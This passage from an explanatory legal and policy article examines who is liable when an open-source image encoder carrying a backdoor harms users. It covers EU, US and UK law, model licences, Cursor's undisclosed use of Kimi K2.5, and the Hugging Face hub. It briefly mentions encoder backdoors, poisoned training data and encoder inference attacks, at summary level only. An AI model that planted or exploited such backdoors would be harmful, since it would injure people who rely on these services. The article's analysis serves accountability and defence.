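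From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it develops. The app's maker would then be legally required to tell Foodlab, whereas today it can choose whether to do so.

### Who must pay

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a right to compensation from the makers of defective products without having to prove that the maker was careless. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. If the maker released the app in 2024 and has since made only minor updates, the 1985 directive still governs the claim, and it is less clear whether that directive covers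 software.

Software is a product under the new directive however customers get it, so the provider of a website-only version of the recogniser could still face a claim for compensation, even though the Cyber Resilience Act would not cover that version.

A manufacturer is also liable for defects in the components it builds into its product. The directive's preamble covers a nearly identical case, in which a manufacturer integrates free software supplied outside any commercial activity. The injured person can hold the manufacturer liable but not the software's author. The woman can therefore claim against the company that sold her the app. The disclaimer in Foodlab's licence does not affect her claim, because she never accepted that licence and the directive does not let companies limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

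She would still have to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Few patients could find a backdoor in an encoder, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as which encoder it used and how it tested it. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Labelling satay a salad may qualify.
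- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A small company's limited budget for testing doesn't count towards this defence. The defence would be weak for a BadEncoder-style backdoor, which researchers described in 2021 and can sometimes detect, but stronger for the dormant backdoors that scanners missed in Jin and colleagues' tests. Some countries may exclude this defence for certain products.

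A company cannot reduce what it owes the woman by blaming an attacker. If a prankster had put the pattern on her box, the app's maker would still owe her the full amount, though it could try to recover the money from the prankster. A court may reduce the amount if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring an ingredient list on the box.

Many encoder failures cause losses that the directive does not cover. It compensates natural persons for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. An insurer that pays false claims because of altered photographs suffers a purely economic loss and has to rely on its contracts. Users whose stored embeddings leak would turn to data protection law.

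### Whether the app's maker can recover the money

If Foodlab published the encoder outside any commercial activity, the app's maker cannot recover the compensation from Foodlab under the directive. The MIT licence's disclaimer is an obstacle to recovering it under contract law. If Foodlab had planted the backdoor on purpose, the disclaimer would probably not protect it, because European legal systems generally do not let people exclude liability for harm they intended.

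The outcome changes if Foodlab supplied the encoder as part of its business, which it could do without charging for it. Foodlab would then be the maker of a defective component, and the woman could claim the whole sum from either company. If the app's maker paid her €40,000, it could seek a share from Foodlab under national law. The directive removes this right if Foodlab was a small company and the two had agreed by contract to waive it. It is uncertain whether accepting a standard licence with a disclaimer counts as such an agreement.

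A publisher's warnings have limited effect on liability. OpenAI's model card for CLIP lists any deployed use as out of scope. This would not help the app's maker, because people expect its product to be safe regardless of what its components' documentation contains. The model card could even be evidence that the company ignored a warning. If OpenAI were liable as a component maker, it might argue that the app's design caused the defect. But under the Product Liability Directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies do build products on CLIP despite the warning.

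### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. A diet app is not on its list of high-risk uses, so the Act adds little to the woman's case. Software that detects tumours generally counts as high-risk.

For such systems, the Act requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors. These are the main threats to a service built on a public encoder, and the supplier of the tumour software must deal with all of them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, probably including the tumour software.

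The Act also requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical help they will provide. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, describe such models as able to generate text, images or video and trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. An image encoder generates none of these, so CLIP and Foodlab's version probably fall outside the category. The supplier of the tumour software would then have to meet the requirements in full without being entitled to help from the encoder's publisher.

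### The United States and the United Kingdom

Neither country has a single law that covers software components in general, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. The table lists the rules and guidance that matter most for the diet app and the tumour software.

| Country | Rule or guidance | What it means here | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | The company may not make misleading claims, such as that it tested an allergen warning when it did not | Yes |
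| US | State product liability law | The woman may be able to sue the app's maker, but courts differ on whether software is a product | Yes |
| US | Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Makers of connected medical devices must give the regulator a list of software components, including open-source ones | Yes |
| US | AI Risk Management Framework, from the standards agency NIST | Recommends managing the risks of third-party models | No |
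| UK | Consumer Rights Act 2015 | A paid app must be of satisfactory quality, and the seller cannot exclude this by contract | Yes |
| UK | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Makers are liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is unclear whether this covers downloaded software | Yes |
| UK | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) | Asks companies to justify using poorly documented models and to repeat evaluations of released models they adopt | No |

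As before, the woman's best claim in both countries is against the company that sold her the app. The British code comes closest to describing the checks an encoder needs, but it is voluntary.

### What a licence settles

A licence governs what the app's maker may do with the encoder and what it owes Foodlab in return. The MIT licence requires only that copies include its text and the copyright notice. The Apache 2.0 licence also contains a patent licence and requires people to mark the files they changed. Some model licences prohibit certain uses, or require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions.

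The MIT licence's condition applies to copies. If the encoder runs only on the company's server, customers receive answers but no copy, so the company does not have to mention Foodlab to them. If the phone app contains the encoder, every download is a copy and must include the notice. A small change in design can therefore determine whether the public learns which encoder a product uses.

A company that fine-tunes an MIT-licensed encoder can release the result under its own terms, even as a closed product, as long as it keeps the original notice. Those terms cover only the company's own contribution, and the original weights stay available to everyone else under the MIT licence. But if Foodlab had started from an encoder licensed only for research, an MIT label on its own version would not give the app's maker permission to sell anything built on it. The app's maker would infringe the original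 licence even though it followed the one it saw. Deployers should therefore check the licence of every ancestor model, which is difficult when uploaders don't say which model theirs was built from.

Many countries have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, a publisher would have to enforce its license conditions as a contract, which may not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

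### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that within hours a developer found an internal name beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in the service's responses. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

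Composer 2 is a language model rather than an encoder, but as with the diet app, a company took free weights, trained them further and sold access to the result. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5 and the rest from Cursor.

Moonshot's modified MIT licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name Kimi K2.5 prominently. Financial Express puts Cursor's annual revenue above $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the threshold. However, Moonshot's official account said that Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the display condition applied to Cursor. Moonshot's statement does show that a company can have permission to use a model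 without telling its customers about it.

Robinson's figure also matters under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. By its own account, Cursor used about three times the original's compute, which is about nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore have to document its changes, but mostly for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, not for the public.

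*Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks at cheaper* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Cursor's next model, released in May, also started from Kimi K2.5. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese models in American products after a months-long investigation. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

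### Whether companies should name their encoder

Customers have practical reasons to want to know which encoder a product uses. When a researcher announces a backdoor in Foodlab's encoder, a hospital that knows its software uses that encoder can act the same day instead of waiting for its supplier. Investigators also need this information to establish whether several accidents have the same cause. If allergy patients in Spain and Poland were harmed by different apps with the same flaw, each case would otherwise look like an isolated mistake.

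Keeping the encoder's name secret may hinder attackers, because images they compute on the wrong encoder may have little effect. But in Fu and colleagues' experiments, encoder inference usually revealed the name for about $100 per candidate. The name of the model Cursor reused was discovered for even less, through an identifier that the company forgot to hide.

Secrecy therefore protects a service mainly against attackers who do not try to identify its encoder, and it leaves customers uninformed, since they usually have neither the skill nor the permission to run such tests. It may offer more protection when the deployer has fully fine-tuned the encoder, because nobody has shown that encoder inference works in that case. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which are understandable but are not security arguments. The Decoder, for example, suggests that Cursor did not want to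 admit that it could not build a leading model alone.

A company can also disclose the name to some people and not others. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can demand a manufacturer's bill of materials from December 2027, but the manufacturer need not publish it. When national authorities compile data on which components Europe depends on, they pass it on only in anonymous, aggregated form. This protects the company, but a hospital learns nothing until the supplier or an authority decides to warn it, and the authority must first think to request the bill of materials.

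For the tumour software, the supplier should give each hospital the encoder's name, version and hash in the contract. The hospitals are few and identifiable, they can keep the information confidential, and they can act on it. The diet app has so many users that details shared with them would not stay confidential. If it runs a popular encoder without fine-tuning, naming the encoder publicly gives an attacker little help, because it would be among the attacker's first guesses. A company that still prefers secrecy should at least promise to tell users promptly when a flaw in its encoder affects them.

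### When many services fail together

Liability rules work best when failures are independent. Suppose 100 services each have a 1% chance a year of discovering that their encoder is compromised. On average, one service fails each year, whether they all use different encoders or all use the same one. If the encoders are unrelated, the chance of five or more failures in one year is about 0.3%, but if all the services share one encoder, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once.

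If each failure led to €1 million in compensation, an insurer could easily cover failures that happened separately but might not survive 100 in the same year. Small companies without insurance could go bankrupt at the same time, and their customers could not claim compensation from a publisher that had given the encoder away. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims in this position but does not require them to.

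Using more varied encoders would limit the damage from any one flaw. But a popular encoder also gets more scrutiny, so its yearly risk may be lower than that of 100 obscure ones. Variety helps most when several well-tested encoders from different publishers are available. The download figures suggest companies rely on only a few encoders.

### Nvidia and the hub

Most of these encoders reach deployers through one hub, Hugging Face. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia described the hub as serving more than 18 million people and over 200,000 companies, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

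The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine in large mergers and are not evidence of wrongdoing. Concern about Nvidia predates the deal, and *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) lists inquiries into the company's practices in the US, the UK, the EU, France, South Korea and China.

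Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the Hugging Face hub will stay open to models, clouds and chips from other companies (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*). Deployers can do little to enforce a public promise, so it would be more useful if a competition authority made it a binding condition of the merger. Nvidia also has a reason to keep the hub open, since people who download models from it often run them on Nvidia's chips. A subtler risk is that the hub could favour those chips in how it ranks or supports models, without excluding anyone.

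The hub also decides which models stay online, and outsiders find those decisions hard to predict. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, reports that in October Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online, and did not explain why. A deployer that relies on the hub to block a backdoored encoder has no better guarantee that the hub will act consistently.

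Deployers can store a private copy of a model so that their service keeps running if the hub removes the model or changes its terms. CLIP ViT-L/14's 0.4 billion weights take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which costs a few cents a month in storage. A private copy does not replace the hub's other functions, such as warning users about a malicious file or preserving the evidence.

### Who could pay for upkeep

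Signing releases, answering reports, testing for new attacks and training a corrected version all cost money. At present, publishers who earn nothing from the encoder pay most of this cost, or the work does not get done.

| Who might pay | Reason to pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Protects its reputation and knows the encoder best | Gets no income from old models, and charging for them brings legal duties |
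| Deployers together | They bear the liability when the encoder fails | Each can leave the cost to the others |
| Hub's owner | The hub's value depends on trust in its files | May favour models that suit its other business |
| Governments | Many public and private services depend on the same few encoders | Funding is slow and can end with a budget |

Deployers have the strongest reason to pay for an encoder's upkeep because they owe the compensation. If upkeep cost €400,000 a year and 2,000 companies shared it equally, each would pay €200, far less than it would spend on testing the encoder alone. But a company that pays nothing gets the same encoder. If only 20 companies contribute, each pays €20,000, and some of them will probably stop contributing too. Large customers could reduce this problem by buying only from suppliers that contribute.

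EU law allows such an arrangement. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, financial support from manufacturers does not by itself turn a free component into a commercial product, so deployers can fund Foodlab without making it liable. The Act also lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for free software, and companies that use the software or public bodies could pay for them. An independent laboratory could then test an encoder once for everyone who uses it.

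Paid support is riskier for the publisher, because the Act's preamble suggests that charging more for technical support than it costs can make a release commercial. The Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarises it, is more lenient and does not treat a release as commercial merely because users can buy support separately. Since the guidance does not bind courts, a publisher that relies on income from support contracts cannot yet be sure which duties it has.
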